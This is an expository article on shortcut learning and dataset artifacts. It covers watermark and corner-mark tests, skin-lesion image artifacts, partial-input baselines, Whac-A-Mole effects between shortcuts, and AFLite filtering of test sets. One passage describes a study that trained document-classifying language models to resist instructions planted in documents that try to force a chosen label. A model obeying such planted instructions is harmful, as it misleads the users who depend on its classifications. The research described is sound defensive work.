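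The ranking is also noisier than a reader might assume from the decimals. With two validation examples in a rare group, accuracy on that group can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and Delzer and Bender themselves say that choosing a model on that basis is unreliable. They also trained only one starting model per dataset.

Comparing scores by group differs from the paired comparison because the groups contain different pictures. Researchers could have tested each face with and without the watermark, but they could not do the same with the tissue slides, because the artifact was a colour cast from the hospital's equipment and each slide came from only one hospital. A difference between the slide groups might partly reflect the patients or how each hospital prepared its samples.

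### When more than the artifact changes

The second premise, that the two versions of an item differ only in A, is hard to satisfy because adding an artifact can also hide part of the image, as when a square is pasted over a cat's ear. Linhardt and colleagues acknowledge that even an ideal model may react if the artifact covers a relevant part of the image. For the mountain bikes, they therefore shrank each picture to fit inside the grey frame instead of pasting the frame over the edges. This preserves the evidence near the border but also makes everything in the framed version smaller. Shrinking the clean pictures by the same amount and giving them a neutral border would have isolated the frame's effect.

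An edit can also add evidence for the wrong class. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022), in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, imagine two models that tell cats from trucks. One recognises cats only by their pointed ears, and the other uses the whole animal. A large rectangle over the ears makes the first model fail by hiding them. The second model may fail too, because the rectangle has long straight edges like a truck. The two failures look the same in the score, although the second model did not need the ears.

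Their experiments show that this happens. They cut photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffled the pieces. Researchers had used this test to measure how much a model relies on overall shape. Five separately trained copies of a standard network all tended to answer "truck", whereas the extra mistakes would be expected to spread over many classes if the shuffling only destroyed shape. When the researchers retrained the models without trucks and covered part of each picture with a rectangle, the models tended to answer "boat".

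To compare models, they devised an index that rises when the extra mistakes are concentrated in one class consistently across training runs. The standard network scored 0.09 with random noise and 2.82 with shuffling. A network trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, scored only 0.31 on the shuffled pictures. With black rectangles, the CutMix network scored higher than the standard one, 2.20 against 1.25, though the CutMix score varied a lot between runs. The side effect of an edit therefore depends on the model as well as the edit, so comparing two models' gaps can be misleading even when both are tested on the same marked pictures. Replacing black patches with patterned ones changed the measured robustness by more than the margin of error.

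As a control, researchers can train another model on data that never contained the planted artifact and give it the same two tests. In the chest X-ray experiment by Palepu and Beam, the network trained on ordinary X-rays had almost the same score whether or not the test images carried symbols, so the symbols neither hid anything important nor suggested a diagnosis by themselves. Suppose instead that a cat-and-dog model trained without squares lost 4 points when squares were added to the test images. Then roughly 26 of the 30 points the other model lost would be due to what it had learned about squares. This is an estimate because the two models may react differently to a covered ear. Researchers can also avoid training a second model by testing the original one with a mark of the same size in the same place that never appeared in training, such as a grey disc.

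### A mark that gives away part of the answer

Accuracy is sometimes higher on the artifact-bearing set, which makes the gap negative. *Zuse* (Imam, 2026) describes a case from November 2026. Zuse is a family of language models that read a document and return a probability for each option on a fixed list, for example to route a customer's message to the right department. A document can contain a planted instruction to choose a particular option. To make the models resist these instructions, Imam added some to the training documents and left the correct labels unchanged.

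Every planted note named a wrong option, so the model could learn to cross that option off. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of cases in which it chose the option named in the note fell from 37.6 to 0.2 per cent, but accuracy was higher with the notes (81.7 per cent) than without them (75.6 per cent). On a question with four options, crossing off a wrong one raises a pure guesser's success rate from 25 to 33 per cent.

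Here the two versions of each document differed only in the note, but the note carried information about the label, much as a square does in a reversed test set. It would be wrong to read a negative gap as exceptional robustness, because a model that ignored the notes would have scored the same with and without them.

Imam then let some of the training notes name the correct option. The new model scored 75.5 per cent on the clean documents and 71.9 per cent with the notes. It chose the named option in 16.8 per cent of cases with the note and 9.6 per cent without it. Imam rightly calls these figures more honest, though they look worse. The run also left out some reordered copies of the training examples, so the change in the notes may not explain the whole difference. The final model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 87.1 per cent on the clean documents and 85.6 per cent with the notes.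 The test notes still always name a wrong option, so if that model kept any of the old habit of avoiding the named option, the 1.5-point drop slightly understates the notes' effect.

### How a second shortcut hides the first

A gap can also be too small because the model has another shortcut. Suppose half of the 1,000 cat and dog photographs come from a catalogue that shows cats against a blue background and dogs against a green one. The model has learned this as well and uses the background whenever it can.

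| | Right without the square | Right with the square | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 catalogue photographs | 500 | 500 | 0 points |
| 500 other photographs | 450 | 250 | 40 points |
| All 1,000 | 950 | 750 | 20 points |

The square lowers the model's score by 40 points on items where the background doesn't help. Over the whole test it lowers the score by 20 points, because the model answers half of the items from the background regardless of the square. In general, if a second shortcut determines the model's answers on a share s of the items regardless of A, and the drop on the rest is g, the measured gap is (1 − s) × g. If s is 90 per cent, a 40-point drop is measured as a 4-point gap.

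The second shortcut makes the model look better by raising clean accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent and halving the gap from 40 points to 20. Both premises still hold, and adding squares to these photographs does lower accuracy by 20 points. But that figure would be a poor prediction for photographs taken in people's gardens, where the model would have no catalogue background to rely on and might well lose the full 40 points. Splitting the results by background would reveal the problem, but only someone who already suspected the background would know to do it. Wrong labels also shrink the gap, for a different reason.

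### An artifact can be present and unused

A detectable artifact may have no effect on a model. When Linhardt and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with the sentence "But that's just my opinion.", the model did not learn the shortcut, even though this sentence predicted a favourable review just as well as the longer one had. The difference was that the longer sentence contained the word "unrefined", which DistilBERT splits into pieces, one of which is "fine". The model apparently relied on that piece, which already had a favourable meaning.

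The same distinction applies inside a network. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, look for two directions in a network's internal activations for each concept, such as "sky" or "road". One direction detects where in a picture the concept occurs, but this alone does not show whether the concept affects the network's answer. To test that, they change the activations along the other direction and watch the output. In one picture that the network had classified as a driveway with 69 per cent confidence, they replaced the internal encoding of the road with that of a building, and the answer changed to "apartment building". Likewise, finding a watermark detector inside a network would be a reason to run the paired test but could not replace it.

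In an audit published in October 2026, Xin examines both questions for GooseReason-0.7M, the collection of 700,000 multiple-choice questions with original right answers and synthetic wrong ones. A model trained on it might learn to recognise the original text instead of reasoning.

To test whether the difference is detectable, Xin trained a classifier on five surface statistics of each option, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. Over 315,499 options, it reached an AUC of 0.562, where guessing gives 0.5. The signal is weak but real, given the size of the sample.

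To see whether a model uses the artifact, Xin trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on the original questions and another on the same questions with every option rewritten. Both copies then took two versions of a test, one with every option rewritten and one with a single wrong option restored to its original wording. The gap is the accuracy lost between the two versions.

| Training data | All options rewritten | One wrong option in its original wording | Gap |
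|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.021 |
| Rewritten questions | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.027 |

The first gap is slightly smaller than the second, but it should be larger if training on the original questions had taught the shortcut. Xin concludes that the artifact was detectable but not exploited at this scale of training.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin. Each condition had only one copy, trained for 60 steps, so it is unknown how much the gaps would vary between runs. The two gaps differ by about five of the test's 900 questions, while a single accuracy near 20 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 points, or 12 questions. Which copy had the larger gap also depended on the subject. The copy trained on the original data had the larger gap on science questions (6.3 points against 5.0) and the smaller one on code (3.3 against 5.7).

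The low accuracies are a bigger problem. All four scores in the table are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. On mathematics, the copies scored between 10 and 15 per cent on these two versions of the test. A model that has barely learned the task has little accuracy to lose, and it may not have trained long enough to learn a faint shortcut.

The test's design also has a problem, because a language model wrote the original wording of the wrong option. Xin expects a model that relies on authentic-looking text to choose that wording, but a model that had learned to avoid synthetic text might avoid it and score higher, as Imam's model did with the planted notes. Replacing it with human-written wrong answers would test the shortcut more directly.

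## Other shortcuts that remain in a clean test set

Removing one artifact from a collection of photographs usually leaves others behind. For example, many skin-lesion photographs in the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) include a coloured patch, a chart used for colour calibration. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, counted patches in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images they retrieved and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. Painting over every patch in a test set does not remove the three other artifacts that Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, identified in ISIC 2019, a large release of skin-lesion images. In that release, band-aids tend to appear with moles, bright reflections with benign keratoses (harmless growths), and pen marks on the skin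 with both.

*Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) found dark corners in 9,187 of the 25,331 photographs in ISIC 2019, rulers in 3,445 and ink marks in 621. Its annotations record where each artifact is, but not whether it predicts the diagnosis. There is reason to expect that rulers do. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on fairness in skin diagnosis, points out that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers appear more often beside malignant ones. The colour of the surrounding skin can also become a cue if one diagnosis is more often photographed on lighter skin.

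Nauta and colleagues used a generative model to paint skin over the patches in their training data, retrained their classifier and described the result as unbiased. That description is too strong, because the procedure did not change the rulers, the ink or anything else in the images.

### Diagnosing a hidden lesion

Researchers can cover the lesion in a photograph to test how much a network can learn from the rest of the picture. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, made four versions of 2,594 ISIC photographs, and trained and tested networks on each version. The first was the whole photograph. In the second, they blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible. In the third, a black box covered the outline too. In the fourth, the box measured at least 250 by 250 pixels in a 299-by-299 picture, which hid about 70 per cent of the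 picture and, unless the lesion was very large, the lesion's size. They also tested the ISIC-trained networks on 872 photographs from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection.

Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) repeated the tests in a follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, after replacing everything around the lesion with the average of the training pictures. The table gives the AUCs from both studies.

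| Version | ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on the Atlas | ISIC, surroundings replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.863 | 0.835 | 0.815 |
| Lesion blacked out | 0.773 | 0.723 | 0.727 |
| Box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 | 0.670 |
| Box over about 70 per cent of the picture | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.598 |

With most of the picture covered, the networks still reached an AUC of about 0.71 on both collections. A network trained and tested on entirely black pictures scored 0.50, the level expected by chance. The 2019 paper compares these results with an AUC of 0.67 for 157 German dermatologists. The dermatologists saw intact photographs, but from a different set, so the comparison is only rough.

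Some of the 0.711 probably comes from the box. In the last column, the network should have seen only a large black box on an average background, yet it scored 0.598. The box's position shows where the lesion was, and the researchers enlarged the box for any lesion that didn't fit under it. The remaining 0.11 or so presumably comes from the surroundings.

Identifying what the networks used in the surroundings is harder. For the follow-up, Bissoto and colleagues recorded by hand which photographs contained dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink or patches, and found that each was only modestly correlated with malignancy. A network might combine several weak cues. If seven independent cues each point to the right one of two diagnoses 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among them is right 71 per cent of the time. But the researchers think it more likely that the networks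 relied mainly on differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. If so, nobody could remove those differences by looking through the photographs.

A third possibility, which Bissoto and colleagues also acknowledge, is that the skin around a lesion contains real medical evidence. *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2020) reports that removing the whole background made classification significantly worse, which would be expected whether the background holds evidence, artifacts or both. The hidden-lesion tests can't show which it holds. Like any partial-input baseline, they also don't show whether a network that is given the lesion makes much use of the skin around it.

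### Artifacts that no part of the input reveals

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a partial-input baseline does no better than guessing on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two datasets to show this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. Both start from SNLI, a collection of premise-hypothesis sentence pairs that Gururangan and colleagues divided into Easy and Hard examples.

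The first dataset contains three copies of every example, labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction, with each premise replaced by the name of its label. In the copy labelled entailment, for instance, the premise "Animals are running" became the single word "Entailment". A model given only the hypothesis gets the same sentence three times, each with a different correct label, so it can't be right more than a third of the time. If the model is given the premise too, it can read the answer there and score 100 per cent.

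A premise-only baseline would expose this, so in the second dataset neither the premise nor the hypothesis alone reveals the label. Feng and colleagues added one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F). The nine possible pairs determine the label as follows.

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
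| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. Write U for the code word in the premise and V for the one in the hypothesis. If the nine pairs are equally common, then

P(Y = y | U = u) = P(Y = y | V = v) = 1/3 for every label y,

while P(Y = y | U = u, V = v) is 1 for one label and 0 for the other two. Either word alone carries no information about the label, and the two together carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is all the information there is. The ordinary words of an SNLI hypothesis would still help a hypothesis-only model, so Feng and colleagues also describe a version that consists of the nine pairs and nothing else. There, neither half allows anything better than guessing.

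A test set can be clean of two artifacts individually even though their combination reveals the label. In the corner-mark task, suppose that 250 cats have grey squares in both the bottom-right and top-left corners, and the other 250 cats have none. Of the dogs, 250 have only the bottom-right square and 250 have only the top-left one. Each square appears on 250 cats and 250 dogs, so the set is clean of each square individually, but the rule "both or neither means cat" still scores 100 per cent.

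Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. They trained a classifier based on BERT, which scored 88.28 per cent with the full input and 70.10 per cent with the hypothesis alone. When they gave it the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6 per cent. They counted as "hard" the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, so the extra word solved

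(74.6 − 70.10) / (100 − 70.10) = 4.5 / 29.9,

or 15 per cent of the hard examples. This is a net figure. If the extra word also made the model wrong on some examples that it had got right before, it solved more than 15 per cent of the hard ones.

In one of these examples, the premise is about a boy on a pole who is smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The model answered "entailment" from the hypothesis alone, but correctly answered "contradiction" with the word "camera" added. The most similar training examples, judged by the model's internal representations, included several about children and cameras that had a crying child in the hypothesis and the label "contradiction".

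The extra word may not be an artifact, although Feng and colleagues call it one because it looks useless to a person. Someone who knows that the premise is a photo caption ending in "camera" could reasonably guess that the boy is smiling at it, which counts against crying. The noun is part of the sentence that the model is supposed to read, so some of the 15 per cent may reflect weak but genuine evidence. This objection doesn't apply to the code words, which are enough to show that a failed baseline doesn't rule out a shortcut.

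### Whether models use what a baseline finds

A successful baseline can also mislead, because it doesn't prove that models trained on the full input rely on the same shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this with RoBERTa, another pretrained language model, in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. RoBERTa scored 70 per cent on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 91 per cent from both sentences.

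Two researchers chose test examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly. They then rewrote each premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis unchanged. For example, one premise described a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis said she was riding it in a desert. In the edited premise, she sits on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment. One researcher wrote the edits, and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answers.

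The edited set has 600 examples, half from SNLI and half from a related task in which an added sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa's accuracy on the SNLI half averaged 73 per cent. It was 76 to 90 per cent for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42 per cent when a neutral example became an entailment. On the related task, RoBERTa scored 75 and 76 per cent for the two directions of change. The word-counting model, which also received the full input, scored 16 per cent on the SNLI half and 24.3 per cent on the other.

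RoBERTa could not have done this from the hypothesis alone, because the hypotheses hadn't changed. But 73 per cent is well below its usual 91, and Srikanth and Rudinger attribute some of the errors to artifacts that overrode the premise. (Each label change had only 50 examples, so the 42 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points.) They conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning about what a model might be doing. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) tested more tasks and datasets and found that some models trained on full inputs still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

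### Training on the test set

For questions about pictures, the usual partial-input baseline is a "blind" test, in which a model answers without seeing the picture. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, object that this measures only what the model can already answer, not what a model could learn from regularities in the test itself. They propose that designers train a text-only model on the test before releasing it.

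To do this, they divide the questions at random into five equal parts, called *folds*, train the model on the text and answers of four folds, and score it on the fifth. After five rounds, each with a different fold held out, every question has a score from a model that never trained on it. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model assigns to the right option. The table gives the average scores, in per cent, for Qwen2-7B, an open language model, before and after this training.

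| Test | Untrained | Trained on the other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |

VSI-Bench asks about objects and distances in videos of indoor scenes, and most of its questions are generated from templates. The untrained model scored about as well as guessing would, so the benchmark would have passed an ordinary blind test. The gain from training came from patterns in the questions and answers. For example, in questions about the order in which things appear, certain objects tend to come at certain positions, and the answer to over half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, when a question asks which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention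 them.

MMStar is a control. It excludes questions that language models had answered correctly without the picture, and its final set was chosen by hand. The untrained model does about equally badly on MMStar and on the VSI-Bench questions, but training adds much less on MMStar. If the procedure simply raised the score on any test, the two gains should have been similar.

However, a small gain from training doesn't mean that a test requires the images. On MMMU, which covers specialist knowledge in many subjects, training added nothing. Yet GPT-4o, a much larger model, answered 52.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to what GPT-4o had learned before it was tested.

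Brown and colleagues describe the trained score as a lower bound because a stronger model with the same access might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed. A text-only model also cannot detect an artifact in the pictures, or one like the code words that requires both the picture and the question. The score could also be too high, because several questions can concern the same room, and random folds let the model learn about a room from one question and use it on another. When they kept all questions about a scene in the same fold, the gain on the whole of VSI-Bench fell only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

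Ordinary models don't get to train on the answers to a test, but they can pick up the same patterns from training questions made with the same templates. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that accepts video, on 10,000 such questions about other scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video and from 25.9 to 44.7 without it. The gains are 20.4 and 18.8 points, so most of the improvement may have had little to do with the video. (Brown and colleagues have also released a pruned VSI-Bench with fewer of these patterns.)

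### Exchanging one shortcut for another

When one shortcut is removed, a model may rely more on the others. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, introduces a dataset called UrbanCars to measure this. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object to its right. The task is to classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan, or "country", such as a truck. In the training set, the background matches the car in 95 per cent of pictures (an alley for a sedan, a forest road for a truck), and the object also matches in 95 per cent (a fireplug for a sedan, a cow for a truck). The two cues vary independently for a given type of car, so both match in 90.25 per cent of pictures, only one matches in 9.5 per cent, and neither matches in 0.25 per cent.

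An ordinary network scored 97.6 per cent on test pictures weighted to the same proportions. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background failed to match, and by 11.2 points when only the object did. When neither matched, it fell by 69.2 points to 28.4 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The first two drops add up to only 26.5 points because in each case the cue that still matched supported the right answer. A researcher who knew only about the background, and changed only that, would greatly underestimate how much the network relied on shortcuts.

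The researchers then applied Group DRO, one of the repairs that Delzer and Bender compared. It needs to know which pictures have which cue.

| Cues that Group DRO had labels for | Accuracy, usual proportions | Drop, background mismatched | Drop, object mismatched | Drop, both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background only | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
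| Object only | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With labels for the background only, the network became much less sensitive to the background and more than twice as sensitive to the object. Labels for the object had the reverse effect. Three other repair methods that use such labels showed the same pattern. Anyone testing only the labelled cue would have counted each repair as a success. Repair still helped somewhat, since the drop with both cues mismatched became smaller.

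Some methods try to infer the shortcut instead of requiring labels for it. One of them, EIIL, uses the predictions of a briefly trained network, and the result depends on how long that network is trained. After one pass through the data, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6 per cent of pictures and the object in 60.6 per cent. EIIL therefore corrected for the background, and the drop for a mismatched object rose to 24.7 points. After two passes, the predictions matched the two cues about equally often. EIIL then reduced the drop for a mismatched object to 6.8 points, but the drop for a mismatched background rose to 21.5.

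#### A watermark on cardboard boxes

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many training pictures in the "carton" class have a Chinese watermark across the middle, giving the name of a box factory or a contact person. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 48 per cent on these clean pictures and 76 per cent over all classes, but the low score could just as well have meant that cartons are hard to recognise.

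To find out, the researchers laid a similar watermark over every validation picture and called the result ImageNet-W. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while its overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. The fall in overall accuracy overstates the shortcut's effect. The average probability it assigned to "carton" rose by only 7.56 points, which suggests that most of the new errors went to other classes, perhaps because the watermark covers part of the picture. The rise in carton accuracy is better evidence of the shortcut, and it averaged 26.7 points over the models tested, including some trained on billions of images.

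The evidence that reducing one shortcut strengthens another is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Training on pictures with altered textures reduced the network's dependence on texture, while the watermark's effect on carton accuracy grew from 30 to 36 points. The validation set has only 50 cartons, so the 6-point increase amounts to three photographs. Many of the other increases that Li and colleagues count as strengthening a shortcut are less than 10 per cent of the original gap.

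### Hidden cues in language tasks

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, planted two cues in each of six small datasets, three made of number sequences and three of sentences. They gave the repair method information about the targeted cue but not the hidden one. In the logic task, the premise lists people who are doing something, and the hypothesis combines some of their names with "and" and "or". The targeted cue is the activity, which is "running" when the hypothesis follows from the premise and "cycling" when it doesn't. The hidden cue is whether the two sentences end with the same phrase.

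Reweighting, one of the repairs, multiplies the influence of each training example by 1 − p, where p is the probability that a model using only the targeted cue assigns to the correct label, and then rescales the results. An example without the cue has p = 0.5, so an example with p = 0.9 counts a fifth as much. The formula has no term that reduces the weight of examples whose labels the hidden cue reveals.

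The table shows how often BERT's answer agreed with each cue before and after reweighting. The cues are unrelated to the right answer in these measurements, so a model that ignored them would agree with each cue half the time. The last column gives accuracy on a test set with neither cue. All figures are percentages averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Agreement with targeted cue | Agreement with hidden cue | Accuracy without either cue |
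|---|---|---|---|
| Which first number is larger | 98.6 → 50.1 | 53.4 → 59.0 | 94.5 → 94.0 |
| Which sum of five numbers is larger | 97.8 → 49.9 | 60.6 → 90.4 | 83.0 → 80.1 |
| Whether a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 97.9 → 50.1 | 68.7 → 99.5 | 49.9 → 49.9 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 90.2 → 48.6 | 75.0 → 99.9 | 67.6 → 67.1 |
| Logic | 84.7 → 49.2 | 63.7 → 90.4 | 100.0 → 99.7 |
| What a pronoun refers to | 92.4 → 47.4 | 72.7 → 100.0 | 50.2 → 51.1 |

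Reweighting almost completely removed the targeted cue's influence, and agreement with the hidden cue rose on every task. Scores on the test set without cues hardly changed, with the largest change being a fall of 2.9 points.

The logic task is the most striking case. After the repair, the model was right 99.7 per cent of the time on a test set clean of both cues, so it could do the task. Yet when the hidden cue was present, the model's answer agreed with it 90.4 per cent of the time. The cue points to the wrong answer in half of those examples. Even if the model agreed with the cue in every example where the cue was right, it must have followed the cue to a wrong answer in at least about 81 per cent of the misleading ones.

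Without cues, BERT never did better than guessing on the divisibility and pronoun tasks, so it had no other way to solve them. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the targeted cue in the data. The repairs again removed the cue's influence. With no planted shortcut left to use, BERT still did not learn these two tasks, and its accuracy stayed close to 50 per cent.

### When the exchange did not happen

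Ravichander and colleagues write that correcting for one cue consistently increased reliance on the other, but their results include exceptions. Confidence regularization, which trains a model to be less sure of its answers on examples that the targeted cue alone can answer, lowered agreement with the hidden cue on three of the six tasks. On the pronoun task, agreement fell from 72.7 to 65.2 per cent. The method also did less to reduce reliance on the targeted cue, which the model's answers still matched 68.3 per cent of the time on that task. On the easiest task, comparing two numbers, even reweighting shifted the model only slightly towards the hidden cue.

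On UrbanCars, all four label-based methods reduced both drops when they had labels for both cues, but their accuracy on the usual proportions fell by 6 to 27 points. Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, lost less than one point and cut the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of cue, using pictures in which that cue has been altered, and combines the layers according to which alteration a new picture most resembles. It needs no labels for individual pictures, but someone has to specify the kinds of shortcut in advance, which assumes that they can all be listed.

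Two general training methods that use no information about shortcuts also avoided weakening one shortcut while strengthening another on UrbanCars. Mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures, made all three drops slightly smaller. SD, a form of regularization, reduced the object drop from 11.2 to 3.6 points and left the background drop at 15.0. On ImageNet, a large version of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions from the web, did better without further training than a comparable ImageNet-trained network on every shortcut measure. The watermark still raised CLIP's accuracy on cartons by 12 points, possibly because web pictures of cartons often carry watermarks too.

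## How removing or editing examples changes a test set

Researchers who find a shortcut in a test set often delete the examples it can be used to answer, or ask people to rewrite them. Both remedies can change much more than the shortcut. Deletion in particular causes *selection effects*, which are differences that the rule for keeping examples creates between the remaining examples and the population they are supposed to represent.

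### What deletion does to a cue

Take an invented test set of 1,000 film reviews in which exclamation marks are more common in the favourable ones.

| | Exclamation mark | No exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 400 | 100 |
| Unfavourable | 100 | 400 |

The rule "exclamation mark means favourable" is right for 800 reviews. Suppose a researcher deletes those and keeps the 200 that the rule gets wrong. All 100 remaining reviews with an exclamation mark are unfavourable, and all 100 without one are favourable, so

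P(unfavourable | mark) = 100/100 = 1, while P(unfavourable) = 100/200 = 1/2.

Filtering therefore reverses the relationship between exclamation marks and labels, so the filtered set is not clean in the sense of independence. The mark supplied 0.28 bits of information about the label in the original set, and it supplies the full 1 bit in the filtered one. The old rule scores zero on the filtered set, but a model trained on reviews filtered in the same way could score 100 per cent from punctuation alone.

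To make the mark uninformative, the researcher has to delete fewer reviews. If a cue is right for a share a of the examples, and the researcher keeps a fraction r of those along with all the others, the cue's accuracy in the new set is

ar / (ar + 1 − a).

Suppose the presence or absence of an exclamation mark points to the correct label in 800 of 1,000 reviews, so a = 0.8. If we keep a fraction r of those 800 and all of the other 200, the cue is right half the time when r = (1 − a)/a, which here is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter. Keeping 200 of the 800 (100 from each class) therefore gives a set of 400 that is clean with respect to exclamation marks. Deleting any more of the 800 would make the cue wrong more often than right.

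Even the balanced set over-represents reviews with misleading punctuation, raising their share from 20 to 50 per cent. Some of those reviews may be harder for reasons unrelated to punctuation, such as sarcasm. A model that ignores punctuation might get 85 per cent of these 200 reviews right and 95 per cent of the other 800. Its accuracy would fall from 93 per cent on the full set to 90 on the balanced set and 85 on the filtered set, though none of that drop would come from a shortcut.

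The deleted examples may also contain part of the task. In SNLI, the word "animal" is a sign of entailment because crowd workers often replaced "dog" with "animal" when they had to write a sentence that must be true. But a dog is an animal, and Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting such easy examples removes real inferences along with the artifact.

### Filtering in rounds

The filters that researchers use on large datasets are more careful than the one in this example. The best known is AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a collection of pronoun puzzles. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) worked out the theory and applied AFLite to other datasets. An ideal filter would find the subset, of at least some minimum size, on which simple classifiers do worst on held-out examples.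 There are too many subsets to try, so AFLite approximates the search as follows.

1. Train a neural network on a small sample of the data (10 per cent for SNLI) and set that sample aside for good. Use the network to turn every other example into a list of numbers.
2. Split these examples at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a simple linear classifier on the first part and record its predictions on the second. Repeat with new splits, 64 times for SNLI.
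3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round (10,000 for SNLI), as long as their scores are at least 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2 with the remaining examples. Stop when too few examples reach 0.75 to fill a round's quota, or when the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

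Deleting examples in rounds helps prevent the filter from reversing an artifact. Suppose AFLite deleted 100 film reviews at a time and the classifiers could see only the punctuation. After six rounds, 200 reviews with helpful punctuation and 200 with misleading punctuation would remain. New classifiers could learn nothing from the punctuation, so the predictability scores would drop to about a half and the filter would stop at this balanced set. Deleting all 800 reviews with helpful punctuation in one round would leave only the 200 with misleading punctuation and so reverse the artifact.

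An experiment by Le Bras and colleagues fits this account. They arranged points of two classes in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, and gave 75 per cent of the points a cue that a linear classifier could use. Before AFLite filtered the data, a linear classifier scored between 74 and 84 per cent on four versions of it. A new linear classifier trained on the filtered points scored between 51 and 53 per cent. If AFLite had reversed the cue, the new classifier could have learned the reversed rule and scored well.

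On SNLI, both the training and the evaluation data were filtered, and the result was compared with a random subset of equal size. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Full SNLI (550,000 training examples) | Random subset (92,000) | After AFLite (92,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The random subset shows that the loss of training data accounts for only about 4 of the 30 points RoBERTa lost. The rest depends on which examples AFLite removed. People also lost 10 points, so the remaining examples are harder for them or more open to dispute. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filter may delete examples that are easy for good reasons. One removed example pairs a premise about a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand with the hypothesis "A man smiles."

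The hypothesis-only score of 48.5 per cent is hard to interpret. It is well above a third, but so is the score from always answering "neutral", because the filtered set has many more neutral examples than contradictions. Scores also depend on which network did the filtering. RoBERTa scored 78.9 per cent on the version of SNLI filtered by an older network, 71.4 on the version filtered by BERT, and 62.6 on the version filtered by RoBERTa itself.

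### Eighteen models as filters

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined how much the choice of filter matters. They ran AFLite with each of 18 pretrained language models, then tested all 18 on each filtered set. They used four datasets: SNLI, the similar but more varied MNLI, and two collections of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They trained the tested models on the full training data and used separate copies, trained on a small sample, to produce the representations for the filter. Each result is an average over three runs.

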